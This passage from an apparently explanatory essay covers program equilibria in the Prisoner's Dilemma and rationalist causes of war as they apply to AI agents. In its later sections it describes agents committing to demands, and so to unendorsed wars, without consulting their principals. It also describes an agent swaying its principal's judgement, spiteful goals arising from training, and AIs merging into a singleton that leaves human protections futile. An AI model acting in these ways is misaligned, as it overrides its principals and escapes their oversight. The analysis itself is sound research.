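FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

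PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

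The row program's payoffs against five opponents are as follows:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer the objection that it is unfair to exploit CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This can be described as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect her friends to repay it. They add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.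 On this view, cooperation is worth offering only to agents whose behaviour depends on the offer.

### Proof search with a limited budget

FairBot and PrudentBot need more than ordinary computation, so Critch studied a bounded version of FairBot that searches every proof of up to *k* symbols. It cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Later authors call it DupocBot(*k*), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It always halts, although the search may take far too long for any real computer to finish.

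With *k* too small to complete any proof, two DupocBots defect. To show that they cooperate when *k* is large, Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols, and let φ(*k*) be a statement that mentions *k*. Leaving out some technical conditions, the result is:

If PA ⊢ for all *k*, (□ₖφ(*k*) → φ(*k*)), then for some threshold *k̂*, PA ⊢ for all *k* > *k̂*, φ(*k*).

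Let φ(*k*) be the statement "DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with its copy". If this has a proof of at most *k* symbols, both copies find the proof and cooperate, so the premise holds. The conclusion then gives a single proof that covers every budget above *k̂*. To apply it to a particular budget, a program only has to write that budget out, and 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333 binary digits. The length of the proof needed therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of *k*, while the space allowed for it grows with *k* itself. For large enough *k* the proof fits, and the two programs don't need an endless chain of proofs about each other's proofs.

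Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different budgets. Two such programs cooperate if both budgets are large enough, each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each increases its budget for opponents with longer code.

The argument requires that a proof of "this proof exists" not be enormously longer than the proof itself. Critch thought it reasonable to expect the length to grow in proportion. For one specific system, Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and checked the whole argument by computer. Their bound is enough because a power of log *k* eventually falls far below *k*, although (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ is larger than *k* for every *k* from 3 up to about 3 × 10³². DupocBots may not need such a large budget, since the true growth may be much slower than the bound.

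How large *k* must be is an open question. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks how many symbols the shortest proof of φ can require when □φ → φ has a proof of *k* symbols. A polynomial answer with explicit constants would make it possible to calculate the search limit. As a first step, Levine proposes running the search in a weak proof system for two given programs and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate. Until someone has a figure, the theorem supports a prediction about agents with unlimited compute, but it doesn't show whether any agent in the physical universe could have enough compute to reason this way.

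Limiting PrudentBot to proofs of bounded length is harder than Barasz and colleagues expected. Duclaux and colleagues found that its cooperation with its own copy depends on the unsolved problem of whether PA can prove, in about *n* symbols, that no proof of up to *n* symbols leads to a contradiction. The difficulty comes from the DefectBot check, which requires a proof that the opponent's search found nothing. A proof that no suitable proof of up to *k* symbols exists may itself need more than *k* symbols.

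If PrudentBot can complete its DefectBot check within the budget, it cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot. Completing the check would also answer logicians' question about consistency proofs. If PrudentBot can't complete it, both programs defect in each pairing. Duclaux and colleagues gave both of PrudentBot's checks the same budget, *k*, and a much larger budget for the DefectBot check might restore cooperation.

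### Simulation that stops by chance

Programs can also cooperate without proofs, by running each other. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares it with the proof-based programs.

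When two of these programs meet, one runs the other, which runs the first, and so on until one run cooperates outright. With ε at 5%, this takes 20 runs on average. Every earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate with certainty.

The random element makes the program slightly exploitable. A player who always defects against it gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 from cooperating as long as ε is below one half, so the pair is an equilibrium for any small ε. Against DefectBot, the program averages 1 − ε instead of 1. It needs no logic and only a handful of runs, so it takes far less compute than searching through every proof of a given length. Levine reports that proponents of simulation consider it more robust and less mind-bending than the proof-based approach.

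### Whether different programs cooperate with each other

Civilisations that had never met would be unlikely to have settled on the same program, but Oesterheld shows that some different programs can still cooperate with each other. He considers DupocBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. With one adjustment to PrudentBot, every pair of these programs cooperates and forms an equilibrium.

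DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other because playing against a program that copies you is much like playing against yourself. If PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, whether it cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. PA can therefore prove that if it is provable that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, it follows that PA proves the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

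PrudentBot needs adjusting because the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the DefectBot check. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some probability θ, and it works if θ is no more than 1 − ε. If ε is 5%, θ can be at most 95%, and a PrudentBot that required 99% would defect only because the two programs were written with incompatible values. Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, so PrudentBot's membership in this group is established only for unlimited compute.

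CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of them, and some proof-based programs don't cooperate with one another. When DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same budget, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by symmetry. The two programs are mirror images and neither refers to the payoffs, so exchanging the names of the two actions turns any proof about the programs into an equally long proof of the mirrored statement. The programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

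### Why no program is best against all others

For any program *X*, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except *X*. Against that opponent, *X* gets at most 1, while every other program gets 2 or 3. So no program does best against every opponent, however much it can compute.

Excluding such opponents as unfair, because they react to a program's name or code and ignore its behaviour, does not remove the difficulty. Barasz and colleagues look at modal agents, which act only on what they can prove about how the opponent behaves towards them and towards simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not. Whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some other modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate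 with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot and PrudentBot.

Limited foresight is another obstacle to cooperation. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants, each slower to commit than the last. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach cooperation with the variants far enough along the series. A more patient agent of this kind could reach cooperation with more of the variants, but never with all of them.

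Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough in practice, because nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. They could not turn this into a formal standard. The argument also seems weaker against intelligent opponents with something to gain, since a rival might deliberately write a program that punishes PrudentBot.

### When programs know each other only in part

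Full access to another agent's code is a strong assumption, so Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when each program has only a belief about which program it faces. They used a library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run the opponent against simple test programs and react to the result. Each program scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored −1.

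They first let the programs read each other's full source code. The equilibria fell into three groups, with joint cooperation certain in one, impossible in another, and 61% likely in the third. To see which would emerge, they simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. The share reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5% when they added two programs, each designed to defect against just one opponent. One of these defected against DupocBot but cooperated even with DefectBot.

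They then gave each program a probability for each of the eight possible opponents, with more weight on those that resembled the real one. In one version, programs counted as similar if they acted alike, and in the other if their code was alike. The experiment varied two quantities:

- Transparency, *t*, is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. It runs from 0, where a program learns nothing, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces. With eight equally likely programs, a *t* of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three.
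- Caution, α, is how sure a program must be before it cooperates. A program with an α of 0.8 cooperates only if it gives a probability of at least 80% to opponents with which it would cooperate if it knew who they were.

Duclaux and colleagues raised *t* in steps of 0.01 and worked out the equilibria at each step. Full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these levels of transparency:

| Caution α | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
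|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With caution at 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 was joint defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in joint defection, except in three narrow ranges of *t* in the behaviour version, where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20% of the time. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

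The figures are specific to this library and these payoffs. They also depend on an assumption, because the unsolved problem that affects PrudentBot affects some pairs in the library too. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the programs could not find the relevant proofs within their budgets. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold for each level of caution. In the fully transparent game, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 95.9%.

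One of their more general theorems covers the case where each player could always replace its program with one that looked the same to the opponent but took a different action. A player could then switch to defection without the opponent's program detecting it, so no program could make its cooperation depend on the other's. As long as players don't randomise over programs, the outcomes of the program equilibria are then exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means joint defection. Even detailed information about a rival's code is therefore useless if it doesn't constrain what the rival will do. An agent that can only test its rival on sample cases has this problem whenever the rival can tell a test from the real encounter.

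### The folk theorem and the choice among equilibria

Even complete transparency does not determine the outcome. Two DefectBots are an equilibrium of the program game, because a player who switches to another program still faces a defector. The folk theorem for program games describes the many other equilibria. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz both proved versions of it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the theorem as showing that programs can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of actions, possibly random, produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the payoff of 1 from defecting.

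The construction generalises CliqueBot. Each player's program contains a plan and specifies the exact code that the other players' programs should have. If their code matches, the program follows its part of the plan. Otherwise, it punishes the player whose code differs.

The plan can be very unequal. Suppose player 1's program cooperates with probability 60% when it reads the expected code, player 2's program always cooperates when it reads the expected code, and both defect against anything else. The payoffs are then:

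- Player 1: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4
- Player 2: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

The plan is bad for player 2, but player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. A plan can also be bad for both players. If each program cooperates only 20% of the time with the partner it expects, each player averages 1.2, and again neither gains by switching alone.

Lin and colleagues note that equilibria like these usually need repeated play. Access to source code removes the need for repetition, but the players still have to arrive at one equilibrium among many. FairBot seems to solve this in the Prisoner's Dilemma because joint cooperation is the obvious target, being symmetric and better for both players than joint defection. Barasz and colleagues found that in games with several reasonable targets, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining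 but don't help solve it.

With three or more players, the set of possible deals grows. Oesterheld points out that none of the more robust approaches to cooperation is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. Barasz and colleagues find it easier to imagine two agents agreeing to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma than three agreeing how to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the split. The three could read all of one another's code and still disagree about the shares. Each would also have a reason to fix its own program first, choosing one that made accepting a smaller share the others' best option.

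## When fully rational agents would still fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so even when agents disagree about how to share a prize, some peaceful split should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that essentially two things can prevent states with rational leaders from settling. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. The argument does not require the agents to be states.

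### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 20. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.9, and the war costs each side 1. Their expected payoffs from war are then:

- A: 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17
- B: 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1

Any peaceful split that gives A more than 17 and B more than 1 is better for both sides than war, so A's share can be anything between 0.85 and 0.95 of the prize. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*(A) and *c*(B), measured as fractions of the prize, the bargaining range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*(A) to *p* + *c*(B). The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so making A stronger moves the range but doesn't close it.

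Fearon argues that war can't be explained just by showing that each side expects to gain more from fighting than it loses, as is commonly done, because both sides could do better by settling. A gains 17 by fighting, but it would gain 18 if B handed over nine tenths of the prize without a fight, and B would keep 2 instead of 1.

The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes risk for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough. If the agents dislike risk, the range of settlements they both prefer to war is wider, because war is a gamble.

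### Private information about strength

Now suppose B does not know how strong A is. With probability *q*, A is strong and would win a war with probability 0.9. Otherwise A is weak and would win with probability 0.5. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A strong A accepts a share of at least 0.85 and a weak A accepts at least 0.45, so B has two sensible offers:

- Offering 0.85 guarantees peace. B keeps 0.15 of the prize, worth 3.
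- Offering 0.45 satisfies only a weak A. With probability 1 − *q*, B keeps 0.55 of the prize, worth 11. With probability *q*, A is strong and fights, and B can expect only 1.

On average the low offer is worth 11(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 11 − 10*q*, which is more than 3 whenever *q* is below 0.8. If *q* is one half, the low offer is worth 6, so B should make it even though it leads to war half the time. B can reason without error and still end up at war because it lacks a fact about A.

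A can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong. If B believed the announcement, a weak A would make it too and get 0.85 instead of 0.45. Fearon proves a similar result for a model in which one side makes a demand and the other has private information about its costs of fighting. As long as the first side doesn't randomise its demands, announcements alone leave the risk of war unchanged. In July 1914, German leaders largely discounted warnings from St Petersburg that Russia would fight for Serbia, because they knew Russia had a reason to give such warnings whether or not they were true. Mobilising an army is more convincing because it creates a real risk of war, which a less determined state might not dare to take.

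If a strong A can show B evidence that a weak A could not produce, it can convince B of its strength even where talk fails. B then knows the odds and can make an offer that A will accept. A gains if B shares some of what they save by not fighting. For example, if B gives A a share equal to A's proven chance of winning, a strong A gets 18 instead of the 17 it could expect from war, and B gets 2 instead of 1.

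Disclosure can then spread. If there are many possible levels of strength, the strongest agents prove theirs to avoid an offer based on the average. The strongest of the remaining agents then have the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the weakest are left, who gain nothing by disclosing. Clifton and colleagues note that the possibility of proof is sometimes enough to make every agent disclose everything.

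A may still refuse to disclose its strength if doing so would reduce its advantage. Suppose A's strength comes from a secret weapon, and B could build a partial defence after seeing it, cutting A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7. A share equal to this new chance would be worth 14 to A, but A can expect 17 if it keeps the secret and fights.

Fearon finds this problem in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about how its army had improved. But Japan could not convince the Russians just by telling them, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

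Agents that can bind themselves can avoid this problem. A could reveal both its strength and its secret on condition that B first commits to not using the secret and to settling the dispute by a lottery instead of a fight, with A winning the lottery with probability 0.9. Alternatively, both agents could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only what the originals need to reach a bargain. Clifton and colleagues cite a result that agents capable of such conditional disclosure and commitment always have an efficient equilibrium. So if private information still leads agents that can bind themselves to fight in every equilibrium, conditional disclosure must be infeasible.

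In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day make selective disclosure possible. But technology could also make deception more effective, and Assadi thinks nobody should be very confident about whether disclosure or deception will prevail.

Fearon's account also assumes, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, that rational agents with the same information hold the same beliefs. The universal learners described earlier need not satisfy this assumption, because their priors depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. After studying the same evidence, A could put its own chance of winning at 0.9 while B puts its own at 0.3. A would then insist on at least 17 and B on at least 5, which add up to more than the prize. Disclosure would not help, since neither is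 hiding anything. A long shared history would bring their forecasts closer, but agents about to fight for the first time may have little relevant history.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

Even if both sides know the odds, they may be unable to rely on each other to keep an agreement. Suppose the prize is indivisible, like a throne or a holy site. Giving it to one side leaves the other with nothing, while war is worth 17 to A and 1 to B. A lottery that A wins with probability 0.9 is better for both than war, since it is worth 18 to A and 2 to B. But whoever loses the lottery gets nothing, and so has a reason to fight rather than accept the result.

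The difficulty comes after the draw. If A loses and attacks anyway, it gets a second chance at the prize. As long as B accepts its own losses, A's overall chance of winning becomes

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

B has no reason to accept losing the lottery either, because fighting is worth 1 to B and conceding is worth nothing. Without enforcement, whichever side loses will fight, so the lottery saves neither side anything.

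Fearon accepts that indivisible prizes could in principle cause a rational war, but doubts that they often do. Most disputes involve several issues, and the sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting. A could also take the whole prize and pay B 2, if A can't seize the money back later. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility doesn't explain war at all, because some settlements would still be better for both sides than fighting. On that view, the two sides lack a way to hold each other to a settlement.

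Two agents can sometimes divide a prize without outside enforcement because neither would gain by attacking. Suppose A holds 18 of a prize worth 20 and B holds 2. If attacking would leave A with an expected 17 and B with an expected 1, neither attacks. But if striking first gives a large enough advantage, no division is stable. Suppose A wins with probability 0.96 if it strikes first, but only 0.84 if B does. A will then attack unless it has at least 0.91 of the prize, and B will attack unless A has at most 0.89, so no split satisfies both. In general, a stable split exists only if the gap between A's two probabilities of winning is smaller than the combined costs of war as a share of the prize, which here are 0.1.

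The threat of retaliation, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, doesn't help if the first strike eliminates the other player. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often large enough to rule out every stable split. He thinks smaller advantages mainly narrow the range of stable splits, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

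### Power that is about to shift

A peaceful split may also fail because one side is becoming stronger. Suppose the same prize provides an income of 2 a year, with each year counting 0.9 times as much as the one before, so its total value is still 20. A and B are evenly matched this year, but from next year A would win a war with probability 0.9. War still costs each side 1, and the winner takes all the income from then on.

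If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9. If it waits, A will leave it only 0.05 of the income from next year onwards, because by then B could get no more by fighting. That is worth 0.9 today. Even if A also gives B all of this year's income, B gets only 2.9 by waiting, so it attacks.

Both would do better by dividing the income equally for ever, which is worth 10 to each. A would gladly promise this now, but next year it could demand more, and B knows it. Fearon gives a general condition for such a preventive war:

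δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor, and *c* is B's cost of war divided by one year's income from the prize. In the example, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.005. If A's chance rose only to 0.56, A could still prevent war by giving up this year's income, but at 0.57 it could not. This fits Powell's argument that bargaining breaks down when shifts in power are large and rapid.

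B attacks because it dislikes the peace terms it would have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon sees a similar motive in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914, when its leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Better forecasting doesn't solve this problem, and can even create it, because B attacks only if it foresees the shift in power.

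The rising side can sometimes avoid war by limiting its own growth or by transferring some sources of its strength to its rival. War is harder to avoid if the disputed prize is itself a source of power. In one of Assadi's examples, two countries agree that the first would win a war with probability 60%. Giving the first country a matching 60% of the disputed resources could strengthen it enough to demand more. Fearon suggests this helps explain why Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for further concessions.

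### What commitment and disclosure can cure

Agents that can inspect each other's source code and bind their future actions might escape many of these wars. Clifton and colleagues ask which causes of conflict would remain. They sort costly conflict between agents that maximise expected utility by cause, and argue that their list is complete except for a few implausible cases. Their main conclusions are as follows:

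| Cause of conflict | What commitment and disclosure can do |
|---|---|
| Private information | Reveal a settlement that both sides prefer, if the agents can make disclosure verifiable and safe |
| Inability to commit | Make that settlement binding |
| Miscoordination | Reduce the risk, but not remove it |
| Goals that favour conflict | Little, if fighting costs one side nothing by its own standards |

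The parties could make an agreement binding by, for example, building a joint successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty, or placing deposits in escrow that they lose if they break it. Assadi discusses escrow as a possible security for peace treaties. In the lottery example, A could expect 17 from attacking after losing the draw, so only a deposit of more than 17 would deter it. The deposit would also have to be held where neither side could seize it.

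Rivals who build an enforcement machine together must also trust the engineering. Assadi gives the example of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to hide malicious behaviour in software for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The software had to behave correctly in testing but later certify fake nuclear weapons as real, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

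Clifton and colleagues give two reasons why early AGIs might be unable to use these solutions. They might become capable of destructive conflict before they learned to design trustworthy successors, or they might fall dangerously behind while building them. Both reasons matter less for mature agents with unlimited computation. A third reason, which concerns fundamental limits, is that the only way to learn how willing a complex civilisation is to fight might be to run simulations of it that take a great deal of computation. Unlimited computation would make the simulations feasible, but it would not prove that the civilisation had described itself accurately.

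In one implausible case in the program game, an agent might submit DefectBot instead of FairBot because it fears an opponent that severely punishes FairBot but only defects against DefectBot. This requires a game in which punishment is worse than joint defection. Expected-utility reasoning allows this choice if the agent assigns a high enough probability to such opponents.

### Goals that favour conflict

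Some agents have goals that make peace less attractive. Two evenly matched agents who like risk might each value a share *x* of the prize at *x*². War then has an expected value of 0.45 for each, which is 0.5 minus 0.05 for losses from fighting. Each would need a peaceful share of at least about 0.67 to do as well, and they cannot both have that much. Both would still prefer an enforceable lottery to war, since it offers the same gamble without those losses.

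Spite also narrows the bargaining range. In the earlier example, A would win a prize of 20 with probability 0.9, and war costs each side 1. If A subtracts B's payoff from its own when judging an outcome, B's loss from war offsets A's own. The lowest amount A will accept then rises from 17 to 18, while B will still concede up to 19. If B is equally spiteful, it will concede no more than 18. The only split both will accept gives A 18 and B 2, and it is no better than war for either side.

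Clifton and colleagues describe two extreme kinds of agent for which there may be no outcome that both sides prefer to conflict. A purely spiteful agent cares only about making the other worse off. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Clifton and colleagues consider such extremes unlikely, but milder versions could arise through selection. For example, if a training process rewards agents for scoring higher than their opponents, an agent can benefit from lowering an opponent's score even if its own score also falls somewhat.

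Perfect alignment would preserve such goals in every copy.

### Miscoordination and commitment races

Two agents without spite or secrets can still fight over how to share the benefits of peace. In the original example, peace saves 2 in total, because the prize is worth 20 and the two sides' payoffs from war add up to 18. Suppose each side commits to a minimum demand before seeing the other's. A modest agent insists on at least 0.5 of the 2, and a tough agent on at least 1.5. If both are modest, they share the remainder equally. If both are tough, they fight. Each side's gain over war is then:

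| | B modest | B tough |
|---|---|---|
| **A modest** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **A tough** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. If A thinks B will make a modest demand with probability *r*, a tough demand is worth 1.5*r* to A and a modest one is worth 0.5 + 0.5*r*, so a tough demand is better whenever *r* is above one half. If each side thinks the other will probably make a modest demand, both commit to tough demands and fight. They can know the exact odds of war and still be unable to stop it, because each has committed to a demand the other will not accept.

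The order in which they commit also matters. If B visibly commits to being tough before A has committed, A's best response is to be modest, since 0.5 is better than 0. Whoever commits first gets 1.5. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo described the resulting incentive to hurry as the problem of commitment races.

Thinking about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. If A works out that B is committed to being tough, A will want to give in, and if B foresees this, it has more reason to commit. If A had instead committed to a tough demand without considering B, B would have had reason to yield. Each agent may gain by committing while it still knows little about its rival or whether the commitment is wise. If both do so, they may lock themselves into a war.

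Unlimited computation does not remove this incentive. Even if both agents could predict each other instantly, so that neither gained by being faster, each would still prefer to follow a policy that ignores the other's and have the other adapt. In the program game, a program that always demands 1.5 without reading its opponent's code does very well against one that reads the code and chooses the best response, but if neither program adapts, both get nothing.

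Threats create a related problem. Suppose A can destroy something worth 5 to B, losing 1 itself, and demands a payment of 3 not to do so. If A can't commit to carrying out the threat, B can ignore it, because A would only lose by following through. If A can commit, B does better to pay. But B may have already committed never to pay. If A thinks the probability of this is *r*, making the threat is worth 3(1 − *r*) − *r* to A, which is positive whenever *r* is below three quarters. If *r* is one half, A makes the threat and has to carry it out half the time. For this reason, Clifton and colleagues warn that more credible commitments could increase the total losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate some of its causes.

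### Agents that fight against their principals' wishes

An agent that serves its principal faithfully may still start a war that she does not want. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a conflict unendorsed if it results from decisions that none of the principals would approve after suitable reflection. Normally a faithful agent could avoid this by asking its principal before doing anything drastic, but delay puts it at a disadvantage in a commitment race. It may therefore commit to demands based on what she wants now, and she may later conclude that they were not worth a war.

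The agent may also misunderstand what its principal wants. Clifton and colleagues point out that people's choices in disputes partly reflect biases they would not endorse, and that an agent learning from those choices might copy the biases. The agent might also influence her deliberation and lead her to approve a policy she would otherwise have rejected. She may be unable to correct these problems once a war has begun.

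An agent that followed her considered goals exactly would avoid these misunderstandings, but it might still not know what its rivals had committed to. It might take a risk that its principal would have approved in advance, lose, and end up in a war that both sides' principals regret. Such a war would be destructive even though it would not count as unendorsed.

### Proposed ways out of the race

Some decision theorists reply that a well-designed agent would not need to rush to commit. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned about its situation, so it can think as long as it likes and still act as if it had committed at the start. If A is updateless and discovers that B has committed to a tough demand, A considers how well agents that give in to such commitments do in general. If B committed only because it predicted that A would give in, the better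 policy is to refuse, since B would have had no reason to commit if it had expected a refusal. The same argument supports refusing to pay threateners who choose their targets by predicting who will pay.

If the rival committed without making any prediction, refusing leaves A with nothing instead of 0.5. Which policy looks best depends on how likely A originally thought each kind of rival was, so updateless agents with different priors may adopt incompatible policies. Two of them could even both insist on 1.5 whatever the other does. Updatelessness therefore removes the need to commit early, but does not settle how to divide the gains.

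Clifton and colleagues also suggest a hierarchy of conditional commitments. If the agents' first demands are incompatible, they move to a second round of bargaining, then to a third if necessary. This works only if both agents included the fallback before their first demands clashed, and each new round can end in another clash.

Another proposal they mention, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns agents with different standards of fairness. One way to apply it is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose B thinks each side should get 1 of the 2 that peace saves, but A demands 1.5. If B accepts with probability 0.6, A gets 0.9 on average, less than the 1 it would get by asking for what B considers fair. A therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, and if A sincerely disagrees about fairness, the two still avoid war 60% of the time. B must be able to convince A that it will accept with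 this probability, and A must take that into account when choosing its demand.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed safe Pareto improvements, which make a clash less destructive without changing the agents' demands. Suppose the principals have their agents bargain as before, but tell them to replace any war with a lottery that A wins with probability 0.9. Compatible demands lead to the same settlements as before. Incompatible demands now give A an expected 18 and B an expected 2, instead of 17 and 1. Neither principal can expect to lose by the change, whatever the agents demand, so the principals don't need to agree on what is fair.

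This guarantee depends on the agents continuing to bargain as if a clash meant war. If they took account of the less harmful outcome that would replace war, a tough demand would always be best. It would yield 1.5 instead of 1 against a modest rival, and 1 instead of 0.5 against a tough one. Both agents would then make tough demands, so a principal who would otherwise have got 1.5 against a modest rival would get only 1. Each principal also needs to be sure that the other's agent is following the new instructions and will respect the draw. Clifton and colleagues therefore say that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version relies on strong powers of commitment and disclosure.

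A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. A principal designs her agent to respond to a threat to do something harmless exactly as it would to a threat against what she values. Clifton and colleagues give simulating clouds as an example of a harmless action. If a rival carries out such a threat, the principal loses nothing that matters to her. This works only if the agent gives in as readily as it would to a real threat and the rival believes that it will. Otherwise the rival does better by threatening what the principal cares about.

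## Agents that merge their goals into a joint successor

Two rivals who would both gain from a settlement may still fight if neither can hold the other to it. They could avoid this by merging. They would jointly build a new agent whose goal is a compromise between their own, hand it everything they have, and shut down, so neither would be left to break the agreement.

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the futurist mailing list SL4, Wei Dai (2008) compared two ways companies can cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts, and forgo some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates new ones, because managers and staff also pursue their own goals. Dai argued that artificial agents could merge without this drawback, because they can build a successor that wants exactly what they agreed it should want and needs no supervision.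 Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton (a single decision-making agency with no rival able to challenge it), which would maximise a weighted average of its members' utility functions.

Agents that cannot physically combine could instead each rewrite themselves to pursue the same joint goal. They would need to verify that everyone had done so, perhaps through a trusted third party. Dai noted that this process might stop once only two large blocs remained, because nobody outside them would be left to act as the third party.

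The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could one day live like retirees in a country of far more capable machines, protected by the same laws that kept the peace among the machines. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that machines able to merge would not need those laws, so preserving today's legal institutions to protect humans would probably be futile.

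### What each side has to verify

Agents that merge do most of their checking while they build the joint successor. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing agent runs. An existing agent can show a false copy of its code, but when two agents build a third, both can watch every part go in.

The two agents have to verify that the successor has the goal they agreed on and that it will pursue that goal even in situations it meets much later. Each also has to know that the other has handed over everything. If agent A secretly keeps a tenth of its resources while agent B keeps nothing, A can collect its share of the compromise and then try to seize more. The agents could reduce this risk by transferring their resources in small, simultaneous steps, but a hidden reserve would still be a problem.

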